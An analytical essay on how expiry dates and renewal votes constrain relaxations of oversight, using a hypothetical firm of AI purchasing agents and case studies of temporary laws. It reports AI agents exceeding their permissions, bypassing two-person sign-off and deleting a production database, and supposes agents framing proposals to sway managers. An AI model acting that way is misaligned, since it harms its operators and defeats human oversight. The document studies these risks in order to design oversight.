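A six-month relaxation with a 90% renewal rate lasts five years on average, and about one in eight such relaxations would still be in force after ten years. Halving the term or cutting the renewal rate to 80% would each reduce the average to thirty months, so the choice of who votes on renewal and what majority they need matters as much as the expiry date. As the last line of the table shows, a shorter term achieves little if people respond to more frequent votes by approving more readily.

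The model assumes that r is the same at every renewal and doesn't depend on the term T, that every renewal is for the same period, and that nobody ends the relaxation early or makes it permanent. The most doubtful assumption is that r doesn't depend on T. Suppose the managers refuse renewal only when something has gone wrong, and things go wrong at a steady rate. If the chance of six months without trouble is 90%, the chance of three months without trouble is about 95%, so halving the term from six months to three only shortens the expected life from 60 months to about 58. It would halve the expected life only if r stayed at 90%. More frequent votes would still be useful, because a bad relaxation would end sooner after the trouble appeared.

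The average life of a relaxation also depends on how much renewal rates vary. If half of the relaxations have a renewal rate of 0.98 and half have 0.82, the average rate is still 0.9, but the average life is about 167 months instead of 60, because the first group lasts an average of twenty-five years. Any renewal rate measured across many temporary laws is an average of this kind and could hide a few laws that have become effectively permanent.

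The firm also should not simply aim for the lowest possible r, which would end useful relaxations along with harmful ones. Suppose each term lasts six months, and the agents renew every relaxation 90% of the time, while the managers renew useful ones 95% of the time and harmful ones 50% of the time. If the agents decide, both kinds last 60 months on average. If the managers decide, useful ones last 120 months and harmful ones 12. Changing the expiry date cannot produce this difference, because the date applies equally to both kinds.

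### Who renews, and by what majority

The simplest way to make renewal harder is to give the decision to someone other than the people who benefit from it. According to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*, the US National Emergencies Act instead lets the president, who holds the emergency powers, renew a declaration that would otherwise end after a year. The Cato Institute proposes that new declarations end within about 20 days unless Congress authorises them, and that Congress approve every yearly renewal after that. But a separate body can also renew out of habit. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal has become routine in Israel, where parliament votes on the state of emergency each year.

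Another approach is to raise the majority required for successive extensions. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed this for terrorist emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would require 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two months after that, and 80% every time after that. By then, a little over a fifth of the legislature could restore normal law. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman describes the danger he had in mind as permanent and widespread damage to fundamental rights.

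South Africa's constitution raises the vote needed to extend a state of emergency only once. Under section 37, which ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2* reproduces, an emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members and every later one needs at least 60%, so an assembly of 400 would need 201 votes for the first and 240 for each one after that. Every extension also requires a public debate before it can pass. Both thresholds are based on all members, not just those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

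Requiring rising majorities for renewal breaks the model's assumption of a constant r and can greatly shorten a relaxation. If a six-month relaxation had a 90% chance at its first renewal, 70% at its second, 40% at its third and 20% from then on, it would last about 17 months on average, compared with 60 months if the chance stayed at 90%. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would depend on how much the voters disagree.

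That dependence is a serious problem for agent votes. Ackerman's ladder works because a legislature contains an opposition, whose members have their own information and something to gain by objecting. Two hundred agents with a shared blind spot may have no such minority. A 190 to 10 vote is 95%, enough to clear even the 80% step at every renewal, so raising the required majority does not make up for choosing the wrong renewing body.

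Managers are more likely to disagree with one another, but in a small group, different percentage thresholds can require the same number of votes. With five managers, a simple majority and 60% both take three votes, while 70% and 80% both take four. The firm might therefore require three votes at the first renewal and four at each later one. Two sceptical managers could then end a useful relaxation, which is a real drawback if they are merely cautious by temperament. Making a relaxation permanent should take at least as large a majority as the next renewal would. Otherwise, three managers could make the $100,000 limit the permanent baseline, and nobody would bother to find the fourth vote needed for renewal.

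### Expiring permissions and tired reviewers

Engineers who build agent systems already work on expiry at a smaller scale, for an agent's permission to use a single tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of granting broad access at the start. Such a permission expires after a single use. The review also finds that existing methods do not limit what many permitted actions can add up to, as when a $90,000 contract is split into ten $9,000 orders.

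Some evidence suggests that agents' permissions last too long. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly reported incidents in which people's dealings with an AI system went wrong. In 44 of them, about 6%, authority given for one purpose had extended beyond it, typically because it stayed available after circumstances changed. Sixteen of these involved systems with low autonomy and 28 involved systems with high autonomy. The incidents come from two databases that draw largely on press reports, and the researchers warn that the figures don't show how common such failures are.

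Not all 44 cases support the use of expiry dates. Microsoft Copilot went on returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Having the stored copies expire quickly would have limited that. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The grant was not old, but it had passed to an agent it was never meant for, so a ninety-day limit would probably have made no difference. A condition tying the access to the engineer in person would have helped.

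Expiry also doesn't slow an agent down while its permission is valid. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent used an access token meant for managing web domains to delete a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Only a narrower token would have helped, because no renewal schedule is short enough to stop a deletion that fast.

The main objection to frequent expiry is the work it creates for the people who renew permissions. Suppose each of the two hundred purchasing agents holds five permissions that expire every thirty days. About 33 renewals then come due each day, and at six minutes each they take more than three hours. With weekly expiry, there would be about 143 a day, or fourteen hours of work. A manager with that workload will select the whole list and press "renew", or grant a permission so broad and long that the requests stop coming.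 The second response is worse because it replaces temporary permissions with a standing one.

Wang and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping, and also that people withdraw from supervision when a system has worked well for months. One of their cases is a driver who regularly used Tesla's Autopilot. On the trip that killed him, it was engaged for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Their study doesn't measure how approval rates change as requests multiply, so the size of the effect on renewals is a guess. But it wouldn't have to be large for a one-week permission to outlast a six-month one. A one-week permission that a manager renews 99.5% of the time lasts 200 weeks on average, or almost four years, while the six-month relaxation with a renewal rate of 80% lasts two and a half years.

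The firm can avoid much of the fatigue by keeping people out of routine renewals. Software can check every order against the current limit and withdraw a permission when the task ends. Managers then vote only on relaxations of the standing rules, where one decision a quarter covers all two hundred agents. They should vote on each relaxation separately, and the firm could allow no more than four or five at once, so that the agents would have to give one up to get another. The cap would sometimes block a useful change, but it keeps the number of renewals small enough for five managers to read.

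## What studies of temporary laws have measured

The renewal rates in the model above were only examples. Legislatures have passed many temporary laws, so it should be possible to replace the examples with real rates. However, few researchers have counted renewals, and much of the published research on sunset clauses addresses other questions.

A study of temporary laws may measure whether the law ends, whether anyone reviews it before the deadline, or whether policy improves. A finding on one of these doesn't establish the others. The purchasing firm's $100,000 limit could lapse because three of the five managers were on holiday and nobody had opened the report. The managers could also read the report closely and still renew the limit. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, writes that sunset measures typically combine a threat of termination with a framework for evaluation. If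 an agency improves under such a law, it is hard to tell whether the threat or the evaluation caused the improvement.

### How often temporary laws end

Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), on Israel's parliament, the Knesset, is one of the few systematic studies of individual laws. Bar-Siman-Tov gives the main results in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, although scholars had commonly assumed that such laws hardly ever lapse. Temporary laws made up 3.49% of the laws passed by the first Knesset and 15.41% of those passed by the nineteenth, and their share has since grown. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020), an investigative report, counts 100 temporary laws among the 625 that the twentieth Knesset passed. Of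 the 74 laws passed in the eight months after March 2020, 50 were temporary, including many pandemic measures.

The finding that most laws expired is compatible with a high renewal rate, so it offers limited reassurance to anyone who wants an exemption to end. If every temporary law ran for two years and parliament renewed 80% of them at each expiry, about two-thirds would still have expired within ten years. Many temporary laws also serve a passing need. Israel's first, in 1949, let the Speaker exercise the president's powers during a trip abroad. Such a law can lapse because nobody needs it any more. The purchasing agents' case for faster orders, however, will be as strong at the end of the term as at the start.

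Even a temporary law's end date can be hard to establish. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that he and his colleagues had found 68 temporary laws in which legislators worded the time limit to make it unclear how long the law would last. A firm can avoid this by writing a calendar date into its ordering software.

Temporary laws have long been common in the United States. Gersen reports that by the 1770s most colonial legislatures had a committee that advised them on which expiring laws to renew, and he describes an overwhelming portion of what Congress enacts as temporary. His evidence is history and a case study, so it shows more about how legislators use temporary laws than about how often they renew them.

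Researchers have counted renewals for American state agencies. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes an expiry date in a single statute from a general sunset law covering a state's agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a count of 36 states, including Colorado, that had adopted one by 1982. By 2014, only three states had never had a sunset law, though five others had repealed theirs, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center.

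Baugus and Bose also collected results from 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the agencies, boards and laws under review, or 21%. The last column of the table applies each renewal rate to the six-month relaxation in the model.

| State | Reviews | Ended | Share ended | Average life of a six-month relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% | 21 months |
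| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% | 34 months |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% | 94 months |
| Eight other states | 105 | 8 | 8% | 79 months |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% | 29 months |

Without Ohio, which reviews an unusual number of small boards and ad hoc committees, the share that ended falls to about 11%. That lower figure is probably the better guide to a relaxation that agents use every day, because few people will fight to keep a dormant committee. It is still a rough guide, because Baugus and Bose selected the states and the years, and people lose their jobs when an agency closes, which need not happen when a $10,000 limit is restored. Many of the boards also license trades, so letting them lapse removes a safeguard rather than an exemption.

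Some of the endings are followed by a replacement that does much the same thing. When Maryland reviewed its State Board of Electrologists, which licensed people who remove hair with electric current, it found too few licence holders to support an independent board. The state abolished the board and set up a committee under its nursing board to keep regulating the trade. Purchasing agents could similarly let the $100,000 limit lapse and propose an exemption for "urgent" orders the following week. A firm that tracks its renewal rate should count such a replacement as a renewal.

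The best-known record is from Texas, where a Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public usually reviews each agency every twelve years. By the commission's own count, the legislature had abolished 95 agencies on its recommendation by 2023. Of these, 42 disappeared completely, and some functions of the other 53 moved to existing or new agencies. At the 18% rate in the table, a Texas agency reviewed every twelve years would last 68 years on average.

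The deadline also has little force against an agency that the state can't do without. In 2009 the Texas legislature ended its session without continuing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, the largest in the state. The governor had to call a special session. Legislators were very unlikely to leave the state's highways with no one to run them. The purchasing firm's managers would face similar pressure if a production line stopped.

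### Whether anyone reviews them

According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center, an agency under review in Texas first evaluates itself, then the commission's staff independently analyze its performance, costs and necessity, and the commission holds public hearings. The firm could follow the same sequence, with the AI agents reporting first and people checking the report against the order records.

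Baugus and Bose estimate that completing and acting on a sunset review can take from several hundred to several thousand hours. If the firm spent 300 hours on each ninety-day review, one relaxation would take up more than half of one person's working time, and five would occupy almost three people. The real figure should be much lower, since the firm's software already records every order, but the comparison shows why it is hard to combine short terms with thorough reviews. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had discontinued their sunset reviews. The reasons included cost, lobbying by the interests concerned, little public participation and fewer terminations than people had hoped for.

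Counting only terminations understates the effect of reviews. Baugus and Bose looked at fifteen outcomes from selected states, a sample they call unscientific. Five statutes continued without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations, while legislators abolished two and deferred one. The firm's managers could likewise renew a relaxation in a narrower form, for instance by lowering the limit to $50,000 or excluding new suppliers. They could not do this if the vote offered only "renew" or "lapse".

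The Israeli evidence is less encouraging. Bar-Siman-Tov found a large gap between how the Knesset uses temporary laws and how advocates often present them, as experiments in which parliament tries a policy, measures the effects and then decides. He told Kotler Hadari that members sometimes see the data for the first time on the morning of the debate about an extension. One temporary rule lets security guards take their work firearms home after a shift. Ministers had extended it repeatedly for five years at their own discretion, and the campaigner Rela Mazali complained that nobody had collected data on its effects. This rule lifts a restriction, so it is more like a relaxation of oversight than the renewal of a state agency is.

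Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, surveyed nine countries and the European Union for Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, drawing on existing research and on how the clauses had spread from country to country. They concluded that sunset and review clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. An approaching expiry date mobilises a rule's supporters, including the officials and interest groups who know the subject best, although the date is meant to put the burden of proof on them. People who want less regulation in general seldom have allies who know the particular rule as well.

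Wegrich and colleagues add that evaluators usually judge a rule by its own goals. When they review a conservation rule, for example, they look at whether it protected nature and pay less attention to what it cost businesses. This bias favours keeping a regulation, but when the rule relaxes oversight, it favours keeping the exemption. The $100,000 limit is meant to speed up orders, so a review based on that goal would measure delays and leave out the tests with forged supplier records. The exemption would also be defended by different people, the production staff. By the end of a term, they will be used to quick deliveries and will know far more about the cost of delays than the managers know about the risk of fraud.

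### Whether policy improves

Most studies of temporary laws measure public spending or economic growth, which have little to do with whether people can see and stop what AI agents do. The results still help check how well the evidence supports general claims about sunset clauses.

Baugus and Bose report a study for Nevada's legislature that put the savings from Texas's reviews at about $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009, compared with $28.6 million in costs. That is a return of $27 for every dollar spent, and the return in Minnesota was $42. These figures rest on official estimates of what proposed legislation would cost, and Baugus and Bose allow for built-in biases. They also cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less in total, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Both results could be true, because even in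 Texas the savings come to less than $3 per resident per year, which would be very hard to detect in a state's total budget.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt attempted a bolder test in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. They studied the American states from 1963 to 2022 and separated sunset provisions into those that end agencies, those that end individual regulations and those that come from the state's executive. They used two methods, difference-in-differences and synthetic control. The first compares the change in a state's economy after it adopts a sunset provision with the change over the same years in states that have not adopted one, assuming both would otherwise have moved in parallel. The second compares the adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that matched it before adoption, so a later gap between the two can indicate an effect.

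Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, the public record of their data, estimate $14,000 in additional output per person, or 59.8%. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives about $9,000, or 27%, within ten years of adopting a sunset provision. He adds that the gains taper off after about five years and that some groups of states show smaller or even negative effects. Leaving out poorly matched states also makes the average meaningfully smaller, he says. For sunsets on individual regulations, the only robust result comes from Tennessee, which gained about $3,000 per person. Administrative rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's executive-led reset was too recent to judge.

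The large estimates are hard to believe. A gain of 27% in ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of additional growth every year, which would more than double the usual American rate. The gain is also thousands of times larger than the savings per person in Texas. Budget savings and economic growth are different things, but a gap that large needs an explanation of how reviewing agencies produced so much growth. The comparison group is also a problem, because 36 states had adopted sunset laws by 1982, which left only fourteen for comparison, and most of those adopted one later. Texas and some other early adopters also produce oil, whose price soared at the end of the 1970s. Unless the matching removed the effect of oil prices, that effect could produce the same pattern of a large gain that fades.

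Quandt, who produced the estimates with Jones, is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for such laws. Its *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) proposes, among other things, a right to challenge a regulation in court if its costs exceed its benefits. Jones works at Vulcan Technologies. These affiliations don't make the results wrong, and the two have published their data and code, but independent researchers should reproduce the estimates before anyone relies on them.

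Quandt suggests that sunset reviews bring most of their benefit in the first cycles, when legislators eliminate the worst agencies. After that, the surviving agencies learn how to pass, and the reviews become routine. This pattern may carry over to AI oversight even if the growth figures don't. If the managers' reviews follow it, the renewal rate will rise with each term. Requiring a larger majority at later renewals would tend to lower the rate.

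### Whether an expiry date wins votes

Gersen suggested that legislators may pass a temporary law they would have rejected if it were permanent. Researchers have tested this in legislatures and in experiments.

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, randomly sampled 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% had a time limit. According to Underhill and Ayres's account of the paper, 13% of the temporary bills became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. So although permanent bills were more than twice as common, slightly more than half of the bills that passed were temporary.

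Time limits may not be the cause of the gap between 13% and 5%. Sponsors may add a limit because a bill is in trouble, which would hide some of the effect, or they may use limits mostly for routine bills that would pass anyway. To isolate the effect, *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* uses the number of children a legislator has, on the assumption that this influences whether a bill includes a sunset clause but doesn't otherwise affect whether it passes. By this method, adding a first sunset clause raises the chance of passage by about 60%, and adding another to a bill that already has one raises it by about 20%. From a base of 5%, a 60% increase would bring the chance to 8%, which is still below 13%. The assumption about family size is doubtful, because family size may vary with age, religion or party, and party affects whether a bill passes.

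In Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, also found that government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. This is also a correlation, but the records of debates support a causal reading, because some Knesset members said they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it as a temporary one. Wegrich and colleagues likewise report that governments use sunset clauses to get controversial bills approved.

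In a randomised experiment in autumn 2019, Underhill and Ayres had 1,639 American adults each read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The proposal had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. For example, the liberal drug law would permit supervised injection sites and the conservative one would increase penalties for possession. Some participants read that the law had no end date, others that it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third group that it would expire unless the health department certified that it had worked. All the proposals included a study of the law's effects, so the experiment tested the expiry date separately from the promise of an evaluation.

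Neither kind of expiry date changed overall support for the laws, but both raised support for the conservative ones, including among liberals. Neither made conservatives more willing to support the liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because one side makes a concession that the other doesn't return.

The political asymmetry is the weakest part of the study. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, so they looked for explanations only after seeing the result. They didn't correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. The sample included 556 conservatives, so only about 60 would have read each combination of slant and expiry date. Liberals also considered the goals on both topics more important than conservatives did. The participants were online workers, not legislators. The asymmetry is not a sound basis for inferring which managers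 or agents will give way.

Two smaller findings matter more for AI oversight. Participants who read about the ordinary expiry date were more confident that the law would work, although a date is no evidence that it will. Those who read about either kind of expiry date also thought Congress was less likely to keep the law if it failed. The renewal rates for state agencies suggest caution about that kind of confidence. A manager might examine a ninety-day relaxation less closely because somebody will review it later, then trust the earlier approval when the ninety days end.

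Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, studied a policy closer to a relaxation of oversight, since approving it would remove a protection against people with power. In three online experiments in 2016, the first with 1,206 participants, they asked Jewish Israelis whether to let the security service use physical measures when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases. Participants were more willing to approve the policy temporarily when the researchers presented that as a compromise. They were also more willing to extend the policy when it had already been in force than to approve it as a new one.

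The participants were members of the public considering a single, emotive policy, so the size of these effects may be quite different for managers considering a spending limit. The direction is plausible, though, because a middle option is easier to defend and people tend to prefer the status quo. Agents seeking a higher limit could propose permanent and ninety-day versions together to make the shorter one look moderate. To avoid this, managers can consider the ninety-day version by itself. At renewal, the ballot could ask whether to exempt orders of up to $100,000 from the $10,000 rule, as if for the first time, instead of asking whether to continue the exemption. It is unclear whether changing the wording would be enough.

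These voters were all people, and they correspond to the managers in the purchasing firm who decide on renewals or could veto a motion before it takes effect. The results don't show that two hundred AI agents would find a temporary relaxation more attractive than a permanent one.

### When an expiry date backfires

An expiry date shortens each relaxation but may increase the number that pass. Suppose the agents send the managers 100 different relaxations, and the managers would approve 20 of them if they were permanent. Over five years, those 20 would add up to 1,200 months of weaker oversight if nobody repealed any. If each relaxation instead lasts six months and needs renewal, the total over the same five years depends on how many the managers approve and how often they renew, as the table shows. The figure of 32 approvals comes from applying Fagan and Bilgel's 60% increase to the original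 20, and 52 comes from applying the raw ratio of 13% to 5%.

| Relaxations approved | Renewal rate 90% | Renewal rate 80% | Renewal rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 782 months | 536 months | 240 months |
| 32 | 1,251 months | 857 months | 384 months |
| 52 | 2,032 months | 1,392 months | 623 months |

An expiry date always reduces the total if it doesn't affect the first vote. With 32 approvals, the total exceeds the original 1,200 months once the renewal rate passes about 89%, which is also the rate for state agencies outside Ohio. With 52 approvals, the threshold is about 76%. These combinations are only illustrative, since a figure from Congress and a figure from state agencies may not apply to the same managers. The additional months aren't necessarily all harmful, because some of the 12 or 32 additional relaxations may be good ideas that the managers would have been too cautious to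 accept permanently.

Still, the benefit of an expiry date depends on how often managers renew. Those who renew only half the time keep far more oversight than they would with permanent relaxations, even in the worst row. But if they renew almost everything, they can end up with less oversight than if they had refused temporary relaxations altogether. The firm can guard against this at the first vote by considering how long a relaxation is likely to last. With a six-month term and a 90% renewal rate, the average is five years, so managers should approve a relaxation only if they would accept five years of it.

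## Temporary laws that suspended a safeguard

Most of the temporary laws in those counts set up an agency or programme that ended at the deadline. A smaller number loosened a check on people in power, and the check returned if nobody renewed the law. These laws are the closest human parallels to the purchasing agents' $100,000 limit. The well-known cases can't be used to estimate a renewal rate, because many are well known for being unusual, but they show who had to vote, what those people knew and what happened when the term ran out.

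### American surveillance powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act made it easier for investigators to tap phones and demand records, and sixteen of its sections were due to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress reauthorised the Act several times after very limited evaluation, according to *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022).

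After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen sections permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and business records. Those two lapsed for a day in June 2015. They lapsed again in March 2020, when Congress and the president couldn't agree on reforms.

Once the fourteen provisions had no end date, no later Congress had to review them. The Act also weakened the deadline by letting investigators keep using an expired power in any investigation that had begun before it expired.

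Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their communications with Americans, without a warrant for each target. A special court approves the programme once a year. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 renewal extended it until 20 April 2026.

As that date approached, an attempt to renew Section 702 for five years failed. On 17 April Congress extended the section by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). A 45-day extension followed. In June the House rejected another stopgap by 218 votes to 198, and the Senate's versions also failed, AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports. Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June. Shutt's *A US spying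 law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* describes this as the programme's first missed deadline in nearly two decades.

FBI analysts had improperly searched the material collected under the programme for Americans, including people connected with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of 2021, and members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for such searches. But a different dispute decided the June vote. President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte had the job. The senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee told Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026), in *FISA*, that the parties had been about to agree before the appointment. An expiry date gives anyone whose vote is needed leverage that they can use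 for an unrelated purpose.

The lapse changed very little at first. The law lets collection continue until the court's yearly approval expires, and the court had renewed it in March, so the agencies could carry on until March 2027. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies still had to hand over data or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Some carriers had warned that they might stop cooperating. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the court to settle any such challenge quickly, while the Republican senator Chuck Grassley thought collection might well stop for a time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the lapse in McKinney's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026), but the warrantless collection it opposes continued.

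This safety net probably made it easier for Congress to let the section lapse, since the intelligence wouldn't be lost immediately. It also meant that the safeguard didn't return at the deadline. The purchasing firm would have the same problem if the $100,000 limit expired on 31 March but agents could keep using it under any supplier agreement signed before then. A year-long agreement signed in late March would extend the exemption by almost a year, so the software's check for stale orders would have to cover such agreements too.

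### Emergencies that the president renews

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the US president can declare an emergency and gain access to more than a hundred special powers, such as freezing foreign assets. To renew a declaration for another year, the president only has to publish a notice in the ninety days before it ends. In early 2025 more than forty emergencies were in force, and President Trump declared several more that year. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, and presidents of both parties have renewed it more than forty-five times. If each emergency had a 90% chance of renewal every year, fewer than one in a hundred would last that long.

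Under the National Emergencies Act, a simple majority in each chamber of Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress can't bind the executive by such votes, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. When President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, 59 of 100 senators and a majority of the House voted to end it. He vetoed the resolution, and its supporters fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress ignored that duty for more than forty years.

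Many of the renewals are defensible. Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions, and a lapse would release frozen assets even if the reason for freezing them remained. But someone other than the person who uses the powers could decide whether to renew them. The equivalent in the purchasing firm would be to let the agents extend the higher limit by posting a notice once a year, while the managers could stop them only by a two-thirds vote. The expiry date would then hardly constrain the agents.

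### British and Australian counter-terrorism laws

In 2001 the British Parliament gave the home secretary power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but Parliament had to renew the power regularly. Four lords spoke when the House of Lords debated a renewal in 2003, and according to Molloy and colleagues one of them was the minister who had proposed the renewal.

A court did more than the renewal votes to end the detentions. In December 2004 Britain's highest court declared that the power was incompatible with human rights. The declaration did not bind Parliament, but three months later Parliament replaced the power with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. Only 13 of the 646 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing those orders, in 2006. In 2011 Parliament replaced the orders with milder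 measures that last five years at a time. The committee that considered extending these measures for another five years debated the extension for 32 minutes.

The attendance figures show that a renewal can involve very little work. A short debate isn't always a bad one, since members may have read reports beforehand or been satisfied that nothing had changed. But Molloy and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Emily Berman, who studied congressional debates on counter-terrorism laws and found that members relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information. This was partly their own fault, because they hadn't asked for the figures they needed to judge whether a policy worked.

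One British relaxation did expire. In 2006 Parliament doubled the time that police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 14 days to 28. After the first year the limit would return to 14 days unless the home secretary made an order, lasting no more than a year, and both chambers approved it. Successive orders kept the 28-day limit in force until January 2011, when a new coalition government let the last one expire and the limit automatically returned to 14 days. Police had held nobody beyond 14 days since 2007, so few people had a reason to fight for the longer limit.

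Australia used longer terms. In 2003 its parliament gave ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, a power to detain people for questioning that would expire after three years. At the first deadline, parliament renewed the power for ten more years. It abolished the detention power in 2020. Control orders, which Australia adopted in 2005, had a ten-year term from the start. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams, who studied these laws, think it unrealistic to expect every such law to expire, and say that renewal is sometimes right. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why a renewal should last longer than the original term. The purchasing firm can prevent this by limiting each renewal to the original ninety days at most.

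### The Coronavirus Act

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 passed in about four days. Among other things, it let police, immigration officers and public health officers detain people they suspected of being infectious for up to 14 days. Members of Parliament worried about the Act's two-year term, so it included two ways to change when its provisions expired. Every six months, the House of Commons had to vote on a motion that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire", and if the motion failed, ministers had to end them within 21 days. Ministers could also bring forward or postpone the expiry date of any provision by regulation.

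The first six-month debate lasted about an hour and a half, less than a minute for each of the Act's 102 sections. Ministers published a report on the Act every two months, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, complained that the reports gave minimal detail and left out the effect on human rights. The motion, which passed every time, covered all the temporary provisions together, so a member could vote against the detention power only by voting against the useful measures too.

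Most of the temporary provisions expired on schedule in March 2022, and ministers extended a few. The votes seem to have had little influence on the outcome, since by then the pandemic had eased and the government no longer wanted most of the powers.

### Whether better drafting would have helped

Molloy and colleagues argue that a sunset clause is an effective safeguard only if it is well drafted and comes with a substantive review. They give several examples of bad drafting. The PATRIOT Act's clause lists eleven provisions that do not expire, so readers must work out which ones do. The British clause on detention applies to "any time" that is more than a year after another section takes effect and outside any period for which the minister has suspended the clause. Under Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001, the powers to compel testimony and make preventive arrests would end on the fifteenth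 day Parliament sat after 31 December 2006.

The examples are convincing criticism of the prose, but they don't support the claim that clear drafting decides whether a power ends. The confusing British clause still brought back the 14-day limit. The Canadian powers also lapsed on time, in early 2007, after the opposition parties outvoted a minority government, although Parliament restored them in 2013. Counting sitting days may also have had a purpose, since it guarantees that members are there to vote. The PATRIOT Act's clause had the least effect because Congress made most of the powers permanent, not because anybody misread it.

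Their second and more important complaint is that none of these clauses made renewal depend on a review of how the powers had worked. A minister had to get approval but didn't have to present any evidence. Molloy and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to blame sunset clauses when laws are continued, since a clause has done its job if it triggers a proper decision. They also quote the constitutional scholar John Finn, who found in an international study that anti-terrorism laws hardly ever expire, but who thinks that counting expiries is the wrong test. He thinks a sunset clause works if it leads to better information and deliberation.

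Finn's test is reasonable for a law that a legislature might well want to keep, but it is too lenient for a relaxation of oversight. If the managers read an excellent report every ninety days and keep renewing the $100,000 limit for ten years, their decisions will be well informed, but a forged supplier record could still cost $20 million at any time in those ten years.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

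The laws described so far each had their own end date, whereas Canada's constitution sets a time limit for a whole class of relaxations. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms, in force since 1982, allows courts to strike down laws that violate rights. Under section 33, known as the notwithstanding clause, the federal parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite some of those rights, including freedom of religion and expression, legal rights such as protection from arbitrary detention, and equality. The declaration expires after five years at most. The legislature can renew it by an ordinary majority for up to five years at a time, and the text sets no limit on the number of renewals.

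When a declaration expires, the law it protects stays on the books, but courts regain the power to strike it down for violating the rights that the declaration overrode. A lapse therefore causes unusually little disruption, because nothing changes until a judge has heard evidence. News reports often confuse the declaration with the law. Mach (2026), for instance, writes in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that the laws themselves must be renewed every five years.

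Five years is also the longest that a Canadian legislature can sit, and section 33 can't override the right to vote, so an election always falls between a declaration and its renewal. None of the other cases guarantees an election before renewal. But the people who lose their rights may be too few to affect the result. Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor at Université Laval, argues in CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) that telling minority groups to use the ballot box is not much of an answer.

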